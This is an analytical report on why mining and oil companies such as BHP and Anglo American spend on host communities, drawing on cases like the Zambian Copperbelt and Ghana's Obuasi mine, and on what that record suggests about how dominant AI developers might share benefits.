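# What mining and oil firms' community spending suggests about how dominant AI developers will share benefits

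## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Mining and oil companies pay for clinics, schools, roads and childcare near their sites, and they give grants to local clubs and charities. Some also sign contracts that promise their neighbours jobs, business or a share of the proceeds. This spending seems puzzling because an extractive firm (one that takes minerals, oil or gas out of the ground) sells mostly to distant buyers, who pay the same for a tonne of copper whether or not the nearby town has a clinic. In good years the firm earns far more than its costs, and it could keep the difference.

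A company that dominated advanced AI and captured a large share of the profit might be in a similar position, with very high income, customers all over the world and few staff at the sites where its machines run. Would it pay for clinics and schools too? Interest in the question comes from an argument called the intelligence curse, which holds that firms and governments that earn their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people. The argument is modelled on oil and mineral states whose rulers live on resource revenue and neglect citizens because they don't need their work or taxes.

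### Four flows of money

Money from mining and oil reaches people in four ways: wages, local purchases, taxes and royalties, and community investment. BHP's *Economic Contribution Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of each from one business, the Australian company's three underground copper mines in South Australia.

The mines pay wages, and more than 8,500 employees and contractors work there. They also buy goods and services locally. When the mine at Prominent Hill temporarily needed samples driven to a laboratory in Adelaide at weekends, it hired a firm owned by an Aboriginal corporation, and the firm's two drivers made over 100 trips in a year. The mines also generate taxes and royalties. A royalty is a charge that the owner of the minerals, usually a state, levies on what a firm extracts. The South Australian government received A$356 million in copper royalties from BHP in the year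 to June 2026, and it decides how much of that goes back to the mining towns. In Roxby Downs, the town that serves the Olympic Dam mine, BHP also helps to train childcare staff and fund better childcare services. This childcare spending is community investment, which means what a firm spends on people near its site beyond wages, purchases, taxes and royalties.

Community investment is by far the smallest of the four. BHP's closest category, which also includes environmental projects and donations, was about 0.2% of what the company counts as its total economic contribution. Community investment attracts attention because it looks optional, whereas a firm has to pay its workers, suppliers and taxes. BHP could stop paying for childcare tomorrow and still sell copper, but there is disagreement about whether it could do so for long and at the same cost.

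### Rent, labour dependence, licence and agreement

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep capital and labour in their present use. Suppose a mine can produce copper for $6,000 a tonne, including wages, supplies and a return high enough to keep investors from moving their money elsewhere. If copper sells for $10,000, the other $4,000 is rent. The mine would still be worth running if all of that rent went to the government or nearby communities. Firms often earn this kind of rent through no effort of their own. BHP, for example, credits part of its higher margins in 2026 to record copper prices. An AI developer's rent would come chiefly from being ahead of its imitators, and might last only until they caught up. In both industries, rent explains how a firm can afford to be generous, but not why it would choose to be.

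Labour dependence is how much a firm's output relies on workers who live locally. A mine that flies its crews in from a distant city may therefore employ thousands of people and still have low labour dependence. The need for workers also changes over the life of a site. BHP expects its Jansen potash project in Saskatchewan to provide around 5,500 jobs during construction and about 900 once the mine is fully running.

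A social licence to operate is enough acceptance by local people that nobody blocks, delays or shuts down a project. Spiller, Htun and Shah (2025), in *Community Engagement and Participatory Inclusion in Mining*, describe it as a permission without legal force, which a community can withdraw at any time. Their example of withdrawal is the Las Bambas mine in Peru, where protests led to road stoppages and a state of emergency in 2015, and people were still blockading roads in 2024.

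*The Social Licence to Operate* repeats the usual account that the phrase began with James Cooney, a mining executive who used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997. Cooney had noticed that communities, sometimes with help from international campaign groups, could disrupt a mine or make it much more expensive to run even when the company had obeyed the law and had the central government's support. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found earlier uses. In December 1996, BHP's deputy chairman, Jerry Ellis, told a newspaper that a company needed a "social licence", or broad community consent. He admitted that BHP had made a mistake at Ok Tedi in Papua New Guinea by not listening carefully enough to the people living where the mine's sediment was worst. BHP had settled out of court with landholders there that June, so Ellis was using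 the phrase soon after his company had faced the consequences of lacking community consent. Vanclay also found the head of an Australian bank using it in August 1996, which suggests that the concern was not limited to mining firms.

The University of Queensland's *Glossary of terms* notes that some scholars avoid the term because it encourages mining companies to think only about threats to their own objectives, which can leave the heaviest risks with the people least able to bear them. This is a strong objection to how companies behave, but the term's narrow meaning is useful for explaining why they spend money. A firm has a moral reason, but no commercial one, to pay people who suffer from a mine and cannot obstruct it.

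A benefit-sharing agreement is a contract that gives a community money, jobs or business from an extraction project. Other names for it include community development agreement and impact benefit agreement. It puts the four flows in writing and is not a fifth flow itself. A single agreement may promise local hiring, purchases from local firms, a royalty and a new road. At the Red Dog mine in Alaska, which Spiller and colleagues count as a success, the agreement brought local people jobs and royalty payments. They add that NANA, the Native corporation that negotiated with the company, owned the minerals, an advantage few communities have when they bargain.

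The firm gets something in return, which the contract sometimes states. In a 2011 agreement, the mining company Rio Tinto gave financial benefits to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people of Western Australia, who accepted limits on their freedom to oppose the company over heritage sites or criticise it in public. In 2020 they could not stop it from blasting Juukan Gorge, a 40,000-year-old site.

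### Why a firm would pay

Two explanations of community investment compete. On one, the firm pays because it needs workers; on the other, because it needs consent.

Milton Friedman's essay attacking corporate social responsibility, *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), gives the labour explanation in passing. Friedman wrote that a major employer in a small community may do well to spend money on amenities there, because this can attract better employees and reduce the wage bill. Suppose a clinic costs $2 million a year to run, and each worker would accept $2,000 a year less to live in a town that has one. A mine with 1,000 local workers would break even on the clinic. A mine with 100 would recover only a tenth of the cost, so it would not build the clinic if lower wages were its only motive.

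Friedman also lists fewer losses from pilferage and sabotage, a benefit closer to consent than to hiring. On this explanation, the firm spends money on communities so that they won't stop its work. A 2010 World Bank document reports that communities may actively resist new and existing mines unless they are satisfied that they will benefit enough from them. If a blockade would cost a mine $50 million, and a fund for the nearby villages cuts the yearly chance of one from 10 per cent to 5, the fund is worth up to $2.5 million a year to the company. That value depends on how much harm the neighbours can do, not on the size of the payroll, and their capacity for harm varies a good deal between places with similar grievances. Spiller and colleagues compare two American nickel-copper projects, one in Minnesota and one in Idaho, that raised much the same concerns. The Minnesota project had more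 trouble with its permits, because city-based groups took an interest in it and because Idaho's permit process is easier.

Firms may also spend on communities because the law requires it or because the people in charge want to. Some governments require the spending by statute or in the terms of a mining licence, and lenders can have a similar effect by making it a condition of finance. Friedman had no objection to owners giving away their own money, but he thought it improper for a hired executive to give away the shareholders' money, and he doubted that shareholders would put up with it for long.

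It is hard to tell from companies' own explanations which of these motives drives their spending. BHP says its commitment to what it calls social value helps to "support stable operations, reduce risk" and attract talent, among other things, which covers both consent and labour. The childcare in Roxby Downs also fits both motives, because it helps parents take jobs at the mine and gives the town a reason to think well of the company. As Friedman warned, talk of social responsibility is often a cover for spending that the firm would have found profitable anyway. A better test is to see what happens to the spending when one possible cause changes and the others stay the same. Automation comes close to providing this test, since it can remove the workers while leaving the mine and the people living beside it in place.

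| Why the firm pays | What the spending should follow | What should happen when machines replace local workers |
|---|---|---|
| It needs workers | The number of local staff and how hard they are to recruit | Spending falls roughly in step with the workforce |
| It needs consent | The neighbours' power to obstruct, and the cost of a stoppage | Spending holds up, and may rise |
| The law compels it | The wording of the law | No change if the law counts revenue or output; a fall if it counts jobs |
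| Managers or owners wish it | Who controls the firm, and how much rent it has to spare | No direct change; higher profits leave more to give |

The entry for consent is "may rise" because jobs are one of the reasons people put up with a mine. If the jobs go, the noise, dust and water use remain, so the firm may have to offer something else. *As Mines Become More Automated, What Happens to the Social Licence*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian think tank, argues that as employment and local purchasing shrink, host governments will look to taxes, royalties, infrastructure and ownership stakes for the benefits they want in exchange for access to their minerals.

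The test is imperfect, however, because automation changes the neighbours' power as well as the firm's need for staff, and a change in spending could come from both. Local workers can strike, so replacing them removes one way of stopping the mine. But they may also be the mine's best defenders in the town, in which case replacing them makes a blockade more likely.

### What would make the record a good guide

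Mining and oil firms' community spending is a good guide to how AI developers will share benefits only if whatever made those firms pay also affects the developers. The similarities between mines and data centres are not enough to support a prediction. Both take enormous investment before they earn anything, can bring a great deal of money to a few companies, and often sit near small communities that see little of it.

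That means considering each cause separately. If extractive firms built clinics mainly to keep their workers, the record is a warning, since a data centre needs few workers once it is running. If they built clinics to prevent road blockades, we need to know whether people near a data centre can delay it, and how much a delay costs. A cause can also be present in both industries but weaker in one. For example, local opposition may put less pressure on an AI developer, which may be able to build in the next county, than on a mining firm, which cannot move a copper deposit. If the law required the spending, the mining record is better evidence about legislators than about firms. If the firms' owners wanted it, much depends on who the owners are.

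### Paying the host and sharing the profit

"Sharing the benefits of AI" can also mean two different things. A developer might pay the places that host its data centres, through local taxes, a school grant or a fund for residents. Or it might share its worldwide profit with people who live far from those places. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes the second, with developers committing in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Its proponents have in mind a far larger scale than a community fund. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes the profits that would trigger such a clause as a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. It also lists two other ways to share benefits, which are redistribution by the state through taxes and payment to the people whose work goes into training AI models.

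Almost all community investment by extractive firms consists of payments to hosts. About nine-tenths of what BHP spent on community investment in the 2026 financial year went to Australia, Chile and Canada, where it has its main mines and its new potash project. This is consistent with both leading explanations, since a mining company has no workforce to house in a country that only buys its ore, and people there can't blockade the mine.

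The same reasoning makes it risky to treat a developer's local generosity as a sign that it will share its profits more widely. A town can bargain with the developer because it can refuse a building permit, but a farmer in another country has nothing the developer needs at that site, even if AI greatly helps or harms him. The developer would pay him only if the law required it, if whoever controls the company wanted to, or if the company took some wider political pressure seriously. In mining and oil, the closest thing to broad profit sharing has been taxes and royalties, and even those go to the governments where the minerals are.

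## How much mining and oil firms spend on communities, and what it achieves

BHP spent $108 million on community investment, including childcare, grants and training schemes, in the year to June 2026. Its revenue was $58.8 billion (BHP, 2026), so it spent about 18 cents for every $100 of sales. Anglo American, a British mining company with much lower profits, spent $128 million, according to its *Tax and Economic Contribution Report 2025*.

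The table compares these sums with the two firms' earnings and other payments. Operating earnings here are earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of what the mines bring in after running costs.

| US$ million | BHP, year to June 2026 | Anglo American, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating earnings | 32,900 | 6,400 |
| Pre-tax profit | 22,414 | 883 |
| Payments to suppliers | 26,033 | 11,685 |
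| Taxes and royalties | 12,368 | 2,635 |
| Wages and benefits | 5,506 | 3,261 |
| Community investment | 108 | 128 |
| Community investment as a share of operating earnings | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Community investment as a share of pre-tax profit | 0.5% | 14.5% |

As a share of pre-tax profit, Anglo American's community investment was about thirty times BHP's, mostly because Anglo American had a bad year. RTTNews' *Anglo American Turns To Pre-tax Profit In FY25, Net Loss Widens* reported that the firm had only just returned to pre-tax profit after a loss of $1.36 billion in 2024. Anglo American disclosed in its annual results that it had cut the book value of De Beers, its diamond business, by $2.3 billion. Adding that sum back to profit reduces the community investment share to about 4%. The percentage would have been meaningless in 2024, when the firm made a loss.

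Operating earnings are a steadier measure because write-downs don't affect them, and Anglo American still gave about six times as large a share of them as BHP did. Part of the difference may arise because Anglo American's payments include those of its platinum business until the two separated in May 2025, while its operating earnings may not. BHP spent about 240 times as much on purchases as on community investment, and Anglo American spent about 90 times as much.

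### What the figures include

BHP calls its community investment "social investment". To qualify, a project or donation must be voluntary and mainly intended to help nearby communities or the environment. It must also fit BHP's "broader business priorities", so the definition allows spending that BHP expects to gain from.

Not all of the money reaches the neighbours. BHP's *Social investment* breaks down the $127.8 million that the company reported for the 2025 financial year:

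- $92.5 million went directly to projects and donations, of which $70.1 million supported host communities and Indigenous partners.
- $19.7 million went to the programmes of joint ventures that other companies run.
- $8.6 million paid for administration, including staff, travel and communications.
- $5.7 million supported the operations of the BHP Foundation, a charity that BHP set up and funds.
- $1.3 million matched employees' own gifts to charity.

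So about 55 cents of each reported dollar went to the people living around BHP's mines or to its Indigenous partners. Anglo American uses a different definition, which includes charitable donations, community investment and what it calls commercial initiatives, as long as each has a clear and primary element of public benefit. A supplier-training scheme that saved the company money could presumably count. The two community investment figures in the table are close in size, but they don't measure quite the same thing.

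How a company labels its spending can change the total much more than that. Among its highlights for Western Australia, BHP (2025) listed A$944 million of "total community expenditure", several times what it reported as social investment worldwide in the 2025 financial year. The same list has A$737 million spent with local suppliers to its iron ore business and A$101.2 million invested in community infrastructure in Newman and Port Hedland. Most of the A$944 million must be something other than voluntary spending, most likely purchases. Buying from local firms may well do more for a town than grants do, but a mine would have to buy supplies anyway.

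Firms do some community spending voluntarily and some because a law or a contract with the government requires it. The standard of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international scheme in which governments publish what mining and oil firms pay them, treats the two differently. Countries in the scheme must publish compulsory spending if the sums are large enough to matter, with an estimated value for anything a firm gives in kind, such as a school building. The standard only encourages disclosure of voluntary spending.

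That separation helps readers work out motives, but only if the host country has joined EITI. EITI also checks the companies that support it, and it confirmed that BHP publishes its taxes and other payments to governments in countries outside the scheme. That check doesn't cover a grant to a football club or a women's refuge, because such a grant isn't a payment to a government. Readers mostly have to rely on each company's own definition of community investment.

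### BHP's one per cent rule

For years BHP tied its community investment to its profits. BHP's *HSEC FY2018-FY2022 targets and longer-term goals* set the amount at "not less than one per cent of pre-tax profits (three-year rolling average)". Under this rule, a company that made $12 billion, $10 billion and $2 billion in three successive years would have to invest at least $80 million the next year, which is one per cent of the $8 billion average. One per cent of its latest profit alone would be $20 million.

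The averaging delays the effect of a slump on BHP's community spending. In the year to June 2016, BHP Billiton (2016), as the company was then called, reported a 31% fall in revenue and a loss of $6.4 billion. It still invested $179 million in communities that year, according to its *Economic contribution and payments to governments Report 2016* (2016). By the 2018 financial year the figure had fallen to $77.1 million, as the formula would lead us to expect once the loss had entered the average and better years had left it. (The 2016 figure comes from a different series and may not cover exactly the same spending.) After 2018, spending rose every year, reaching $186.4 million in 2022.

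A town clinic that relies on the money is safe in the first year of a slump, when the mine may be laying people off. But it may lose its funding two years later, after the company has recovered.

BHP (2022) kept the commitment to spend at least one per cent of pre-tax profit but loosened how it would measure this. From the 2023 financial year, it would assess its spending as a single total over the period to 2030, which it described as seven years, although the financial years it listed make eight. Spending too little in one year therefore doesn't break the commitment, and nobody can say for certain that BHP has missed the target until 2030.

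BHP does seem to be behind on its one per cent target. It says it provided over $775 million in the five years to 2025. Subtracting the published totals for the other years leaves about $286 million for 2023 and 2024 together, and adding 2025 and 2026 brings the first four years of the new period to roughly $520 million. That would be one per cent of $52 billion. BHP made $22.4 billion before tax in 2026 alone, so it would be on track only if it had made less than $30 billion in the three earlier years combined. That is very unlikely, because its operating earnings in 2025 were $26.0 billion, about four-fifths of their 2026 level. The $108 million for 2026 might leave out joint ventures and overheads, but those came to only about $35 million the year before, too little to close the gap.

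The labour explanation doesn't fit BHP's recent totals well. Its workforce, including contractors, grew from around 80,000 in 2022 to over 84,000 in 2026, while its community investment fell by about 42%. The comparison is rough, partly because BHP gave up its petroleum business and some of its coal in 2022.

Profit doesn't fully explain the spending either. In 2026 BHP's Australian and Chilean businesses each made about $12.2 billion before tax, yet BHP spent $73 million on communities in Australia and $19 million in Chile. That is about $1,650 for each Australian worker and $615 for each Chilean one. Local conditions must account for much of the difference, perhaps how many people live near the mines or what the state already provides for them. Company-wide totals are too coarse to show which conditions matter, or whether BHP was paying for workers or for consent.

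### What the projects achieved

It is easier to measure how much firms spend than what the spending achieves. The best-known critical study, Jedrzej George Frynas's *The False Developmental Promise of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2005), looked at oil companies' development projects in West Africa, especially Nigeria. Frynas cited a leaked 2001 audit for Shell, in which auditors judged fewer than a third of the company's development projects in Nigeria to be fully successful.

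Frynas traced the failures to how oil companies ran these projects. They often chose projects without involving the people who were supposed to benefit. They gave the work to staff who treated development as a technical matter, and the projects were seldom part of a wider plan for the region. For example, an oil company can build a clinic in a few months, but the building may stand empty if the health ministry never agreed to pay for nurses and medicines every year afterwards.

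He also thought the motive was part of the problem. A manager who funds a project to keep a village quiet while construction crews pass through has little reason to care whether the project works five years later. I find this more worrying than the technical failings, which better planning could fix.

These findings are more than twenty years old and come from one of the hardest places in the world to run a development project. An audit that counts only fully successful projects also leaves out partial successes, such as a water pump that works most of the time. Even so, the findings are a good reason not to treat a company's spending as a measure of what its neighbours received.

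### The industry's reply

Mining companies answer that people should look at their other contributions, such as taxes and jobs, rather than at community projects. Rio Tinto's finance chief, Peter Cunningham, announced $9.9 billion of taxes and royalties for 2025 and called such payments "an important contributor to the economic health and development" of the regions where the company works. He also pointed to jobs and small business growth. IISD puts more weight on purchases and wages than on tax. It noted that taxes and royalties made up 11% of Anglo American's expenditure in 2014, while suppliers, capital spending and employees together made up 80%.

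The reply is clearly right that community spending is small compared with firms' other payments. BHP's taxes and royalties in 2026 were about 115 times its community investment, and its wages about 50 times. At Anglo American the multiples were about 20 and 25. If BHP shifted one per cent of its purchases to businesses near its mines, those businesses would gain $260 million in sales, more than twice BHP's community budget. Some of that money would leave the area as the businesses bought their own supplies from elsewhere, but purchasing still involves far more money than the grants programme.

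The weakness in the reply is that governments may spend the taxes far from the mine, and firms can buy from suppliers anywhere. Anglo American reports that 91% of its procurement was local, but it appears to mean local to the host country, so a contract with a firm in the capital would count. BHP reports spending $3.1 billion with local and Indigenous businesses in the communities where it operates, which is about 12% of its payments to suppliers. The gap between the two percentages may be due more to different definitions of "local" than to different buying patterns.

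How much a mine can buy nearby also depends on what the surrounding economy can supply. IISD examined purchasing data from two mining firms. The firm in a rich country bought 91% of its goods and services locally, equal to 58% of its operating costs. The firm in a lower-middle-income country bought 21% locally, equal to 12% of its operating costs. With only one firm in each group, these figures don't represent the whole industry, but they suggest that the industry's reply is weakest in poorer countries, where people near a mine have the most to gain.

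### Which money reaches households

The most useful test of these channels comes from Yanacocha, a large gold mine near the city of Cajamarca in northern Peru. *Natural Resources and Local Communities* (Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud, 2013) uses household surveys from 1997 to 2006, when the mine expanded and bought more from local firms, to compare income changes near the city with those further away. Changes in the wider Peruvian economy should have affected both areas, so a gain that appeared only near the city and grew with the mine's local spending was probably due to the mine.

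The study found that a 10% increase in the mine's local purchases and wages was associated with a rise of about 1.7% in the real incomes of households in and around the city. On that estimate, doubling the mine's local spending would be associated with incomes about 12% higher. The gains faded with distance and disappeared beyond roughly 100 kilometres. People who didn't work for the mine also gained, including farmers who sold food to city residents with more money to spend. Prices also rose, but more slowly than incomes.

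Aragón and Rud then checked whether public money could explain the gains. Peru returns part of its tax revenue from mines to local governments in mining areas, and municipal budgets near Yanacocha grew a great deal. But Aragón and Rud found no sign that this extra revenue raised household incomes. The gains seem to have come instead from the mine's demand for local goods and labour.

This suggests that giving money to a local authority may not be enough. Transfers could still be useful, since a new school might take fifteen years to affect anyone's earnings and a sewer might improve health without affecting earnings. Yanacocha was also well placed to help its neighbours through trade, because businesses in a sizeable city nearby could sell to it. A mine in an empty desert with the same purchasing policy might have almost no local suppliers.

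A mine's effect on local living standards may also depend on who controls it. Wegenast, Khanna and Schneider (2020), in *The Micro-foundations of the Resource Curse*, compared domestically and multinationally controlled copper, gold and diamond mines in sub-Saharan Africa between 1997 and 2015. They used measures of living standards in the surrounding districts and people's own accounts of their economic situation. Districts with domestically controlled mines became wealthier, while regional unemployment was higher and living standards mostly failed to improve where multinationals were in control.

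Their explanation is again purchasing. They argue that domestic companies buy more from nearby suppliers and have stronger reasons to build up local skills, whereas a multinational can bring in equipment and expertise through its existing networks. But ownership isn't random. Foreign firms may choose different deposits, or go to districts that were already doing badly. Wegenast and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing places over time and looking for variation in ownership unrelated to local conditions, but such methods are more likely to reduce the problem than to remove it.

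Large multinationals are also the companies most likely to publish glossy reports on their community investment. The districts around their African mines mostly showed no gains in wealth or employment, which suggests that the companies' clinics and grants didn't make up for how little they buy locally. But those measures would miss much of the good that a working clinic does.

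## Spending to secure a local workforce

A mine loses money when a trained worker quits, falls ill or goes on strike, and how much it loses depends on how hard that worker is to replace. In *The Impact of Company-Level ART Provision to a Mining Workforce*, Meyer-Rath, Pienaar and colleagues (2015) gathered these costs for a group of Anglo American coal mines in South Africa. Recruiting and training one worker cost about $55,000 in every grade below management. The least skilled workers earned about $10,000 a year, so replacing one cost more than five years' wages.

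Suppose a mine has 5,000 workers like these and one in ten leaves each year. Replacing those 500 costs $27.5 million a year. If half of them stayed because of better housing and a good school, the mine would save almost $14 million a year, and it could spend up to that much on the town without losing money.

The reason a firm is losing workers determines what it spends on. Men who live far from their families tend to go home, so a firm that wants to keep them builds family houses and a school. If fever keeps many workers off the job, it pays for a clinic or drains nearby swamps. A union that can stop production may win all of these for its members, along with things the firm would never have offered. If the ore is far from any existing town, the firm has to build one.

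This incentive depends on workers being scarce or expensive to train. If dozens of qualified people are waiting for a job, the firm loses little when a worker leaves or falls ill.

### Malaria at Roan Antelope

Eighty years of mining on the Copperbelt, in northern Zambia, show how companies spend on communities to secure workers. The region's first commercial mine, Roan Antelope, opened in 1928, when Zambia was the British colony of Northern Rhodesia, and soon ran short of workers. Schumaker's *The Mosquito Taken at the Beerhall* describes how malaria, typhoid, dysentery and pneumonia killed so many people that miners began to avoid the place. After a surveyor's assistant named Joseph Zgambo drowned in the river in 1928, African workers deserted, and stories spread of a snake spirit that killed people there. Workers could go instead to mines across the border in the Belgian Congo, which were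 known for good housing and medical care.

In 1929 the owner called in the Ross Institute, a London centre for tropical medicine. Its team drained marshes, oiled ponds and deepened the river so that it ran too fast for mosquitoes to breed. Monthly malaria cases fell from 61 per thousand people in the rainy season of 1929–30 to 17.5 two years later.

Schumaker found that Roan put more effort into housing and welfare when it needed more labour, and less when it needed less. During the Depression, the company laid off workers and cut costs, although it kept up the malaria programme. It also spent the most on skilled white miners from South Africa, whom it found hardest to attract. It put screens on their houses but not on black miners' houses.

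Malaria control at Roan and three other Copperbelt mines averted an estimated 14,000 deaths, 517,000 attacks of malaria and 942,000 lost shifts over twenty years. The programmes cost about $11.2 million in 1995 prices and saved only about $6.5 million on treatment and absence. They still made sense because without them the mines might not have found enough workers to mine the copper, which was worth billions.

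Malaria control also needed a patient investor, because a company that expected to leave after five years would have paid most of the cost and missed most of the benefit. *Efficacy and cost-effectiveness of environmental management for malaria control* (Utzinger, Tozan and Singer, 2001) put the cost of saving one year of healthy life at $524 to $591 during the first few years, and at $22 to $92 once the drains needed only maintenance.

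### Company towns and the state company

A company town is a settlement where one employer owns the houses and runs most of the services. The Copperbelt had several, and *For Whom the Windfalls?* (Fraser and Lungu, 2007) gives the fullest account of how they grew and what became of them. From 1929 the two private owners, Roan Selection Trust and Anglo American, housed their workers, gave them weekly rations, and provided hospitals and recreation clubs. The anthropologist James Ferguson later contrasted these towns with offshore oil enclaves, which need hardly any local workers.

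Zambia became independent in 1964, and in 1969 its government announced that it would nationalise the mines. In 1982 it merged them into one state company, Zambia Consolidated Copper Mines (ZCCM). ZCCM offered far more than the private owners had. It educated miners' children for free, subsidised food, housing, electricity and transport, and helped to pay for funerals. It also provided services to people it did not employ. Its staff mended roads and collected rubbish in the mining townships, and ran youth schemes and women's clubs. Nchanga and Konkola had no government hospital, so everyone there relied on the mine's.

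A shortage of workers can't explain most of this expansion. The price of copper collapsed in 1974 and employment peaked two years later, so ZCCM inherited an industry that was already in trouble. But the government owned ZCCM and wanted copper to pay for national development, and the Mineworkers Union of Zambia was powerful enough to demand many of the improvements.

Free services could also take the place of higher pay. Reuben Mondoka, a former union branch chairman, told Fraser and Lungu that miners had complained about their wages and received free goods instead, including blankets and nappies for newborns. He also remembered that the best company schools mostly took the children of foremen and senior staff, while sewage ran in the streets of the poorer quarters. Lungu's *Socio-economic change and natural resource exploitation* (2008) argues that welfare in the industry developed because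 the companies had failed to pay a living wage.

By the 1990s the system was failing. The government had taken money out of ZCCM without replacing its machinery, and annual output fell from 750,000 tonnes in 1973 to 257,000 in 2000. According to a timeline in *Operational scale entomological intervention for malaria control*, the mines had already reduced their spending on malaria in 1980, seventeen years before the first sale.

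### What the new owners kept and dropped

Between 1997 and 2000 the government split ZCCM into seven parts and sold them to foreign companies. Most of the job losses came before the sale, because the government thought the workforce was bloated and cut it to attract buyers.

| Year | Mining companies' own staff | Contractors' staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 62,222 | no figure |
| 1991 | 56,582 | no figure |
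| 1997 | about 31,000 | no figure |
| 2000–01 | 19,145 | 2,628 |
| 2004 | 19,900 | 11,536 |
| 2007 | 27,606 | 20,230 |

The figures up to 2004 come from Fraser and Lungu, and those for 2007, which include some quarrying firms, come from Lungu. Counts for the 1990s vary between sources, but all show that the workforce fell steeply and that most of the early recovery was in contractors' jobs. Contractors often paid about half as much for the same work and seldom offered pensions or free treatment for workers' families.

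The new owners kept hospital care for permanent workers and their dependants, and dropped much of the rest. ZCCM had already sold its houses to the tenants, usually at a discount, and deducted the price from their pensions and redundancy pay. Mondoka expected about 40 million kwacha after 22 years in the mines. ZCCM counted his house as 32 million of that, and the new owner of his mine eventually paid him 3 million of the remaining 8 million. Many former miners couldn't afford repairs, so they sold their houses or moved into one room and rented out the others.

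Town councils took over responsibility for roads, drains and refuse but had little money to pay for them. Money and Chansa's *Repurchasing the Family Silver* reports that the number of hospitals on the Copperbelt fell from ten to six. In the town of Kalulushi, the mine handed three clinics to the local health board, and all three closed. Lungu found that Luanshya's health authority received two clinics but no extra budget, so staff had to share the existing clinics' medicines with them. In Mufulira, the mine's hospital served 31,800 employees and dependants, while two government hospitals served about 141,000 people.

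Several of the new owners also closed the departments that sprayed houses and killed mosquito larvae. Isaac Mumba, who had worked in one of these departments at the Chibuluma mine, recalled the investors saying, "We are here for copper, we are not here for malaria". Malaria and absence from work rose quickly, and most of the companies then started spraying again. Mopani, the largest of the new companies, had kept ZCCM's public health programme, and its chief executive said spraying had cut malaria from about 300 cases per thousand people to 30 in five years.

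### Why the services went

Houses and sewers decayed before the sale because ZCCM was insolvent. It was struggling to buy spare parts for its mines and could not afford repairs in the towns. But lack of money can't explain why services stayed poor after 2004, when copper prices soared. First Quantum, one of the new owners, increased its net earnings from $4.6 million in 2003 to $152.8 million in 2005.

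Donor pressure mainly affected what the state could do. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) required Zambia to move towards selling the mines as a condition of loans, and its hopes of debt relief finally forced the sale. Buyers knew the government could hardly refuse, and bargained for low taxes and freedom from ZCCM's debts to its workers. Most paid a royalty of 0.6% instead of the 3% in Zambian law, although the government tried to recover some of the lost revenue with a windfall tax in 2008. The state had taken over the clinics without the income to run them, and it had to put debt payments first.

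The terms of sale are only partly to blame for the losses. They handed the upkeep of the townships to the councils. But Fraser and Lungu obtained some of the secret contracts, which gave the buyers more duties than people on the Copperbelt believed. These contracts listed hospital beds and school places, and often required free care for dependants and retired workers, so some of the losses were breaches that nobody enforced. The contracts may have left out disease prevention, in which case the owners were free to stop providing it.

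The remaining cause is that the companies depended less on their workers. They had cut staff to save money, which left many experienced miners in the region without jobs. Unemployment on the Copperbelt was 22%, compared with 6% nationally, so a worker who left was easy to replace. Automation was not the reason, since the companies still needed people underground. By 2007 the number of jobs had more than doubled from its low point, yet Lungu found that the companies were still providing reduced services. This suggests that ease of replacement affected their spending more than the size of the workforce did, although the terms of sale also remained in force.

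The return of malaria spraying is the best evidence that the companies funded services to secure labour. They had the same contracts and were under no new pressure from donors, but they were losing shifts to absence. They brought back the service that kept people at work and left rubbish collection in Kalulushi to the council. The need for labour helps explain why spraying resumed, though insolvency and the sale probably account for most of the services that disappeared.

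How companies treated different workers also fits the labour explanation. Chambishi, owned by a Chinese state company, had about 2,200 workers, only 52 of them on permanent contracts. Those 52 had free hospital care for all their dependants. Workers on fixed-term contracts could name only one relative for this care, in a country where the average family had six members. Chambishi also left malaria spraying to a neighbouring company until 2006.

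### What health programmes saved

Figures from the Obuasi gold mine in Ghana show in more detail what a firm can gain from preventing malaria. In 2005 the mine's hospital saw about 6,800 malaria patients a month. Health-e News' *Malaria investment in Ghana pays off* (2011) reported that 2,500 of them came from the mine's workforce of 8,000. Each took about three days off, so the mine lost around 7,500 shifts a month. Ryan's *AngloGold fights malaria to boost Ghana efficiency* reported that the owner, AngloGold Ashanti, put the total cost of malaria at $4.5 million a year.

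The company began spraying houses across the municipality in 2006. GhanaWeb reported that this cost $1.7 million in the first year and about $1.3 million a year after that. The number of working days lost fell from 6,983 a month in 2005 to 282 in 2009, a gain of about 80,000 days a year at a running cost of roughly $16 each. Africa Fighting Malaria reported that the mine's monthly drug bill fell from $55,000 in 2005 to $510 in 2012, a saving equal to half the programme's annual running cost.

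*Multicentre studies of insecticide-treated durable wall lining in Africa and South-East Asia* reports about 11,000 cases a month in the municipality in 2005 and a 73% drop by 2007. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the same place before and after the spraying, so some of the drop may have come from better diagnosis or government work. Unlike the early Copperbelt programmes, this one probably paid for itself through fewer lost shifts and lower medical bills, even without counting any gain in recruitment.

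HIV treatment saved money in a different way. In 2002, Anglo American's coal mines began offering antiretroviral therapy, drugs that stop HIV from destroying the immune system. By the end of 2010, the mines had 9,252 employees, and 1,149 had tested positive and joined the company's care programme. In all, 629 had begun treatment, and 555 were still on it.

Meyer-Rath and colleagues, some of whom worked for Anglo American, used the company's records to model its costs from 2003 to 2022 with and without HIV treatment. They estimated that treatment saved an average of $950,000 a year, with a plausible range of $220,000 to $1.6 million. By 2022 it would reduce the company's total HIV costs by about 5%.

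Four-fifths of the saving came from lower benefit payments and hospital bills. The company owed three years' salary when a worker died or became too ill to work, so it avoided that payment by keeping him alive and able to work. Treatment saved money in almost every scenario tested, but not if the company paid no benefits to departing workers, or if sick workers missed only half as many days as the records suggested.

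The company's incentive to treat workers therefore came largely from promises it had already made to them. A contractor that offers no pension, death benefit or hospital care has much less to gain from keeping a sick worker alive. Fraser and Lungu note that for years people accused mining companies in southern Africa of letting workers with HIV die because unemployment made them easy to replace.

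### How far the benefits reached

All these programmes served workers first, but the malaria programmes reached many more neighbours than the HIV programme did. A mosquito can carry malaria from a neighbour to a miner, so a company can't protect its staff by spraying only their bedrooms. At Obuasi, the teams sprayed about 139,000 structures, including schools and churches, in 53 communities.

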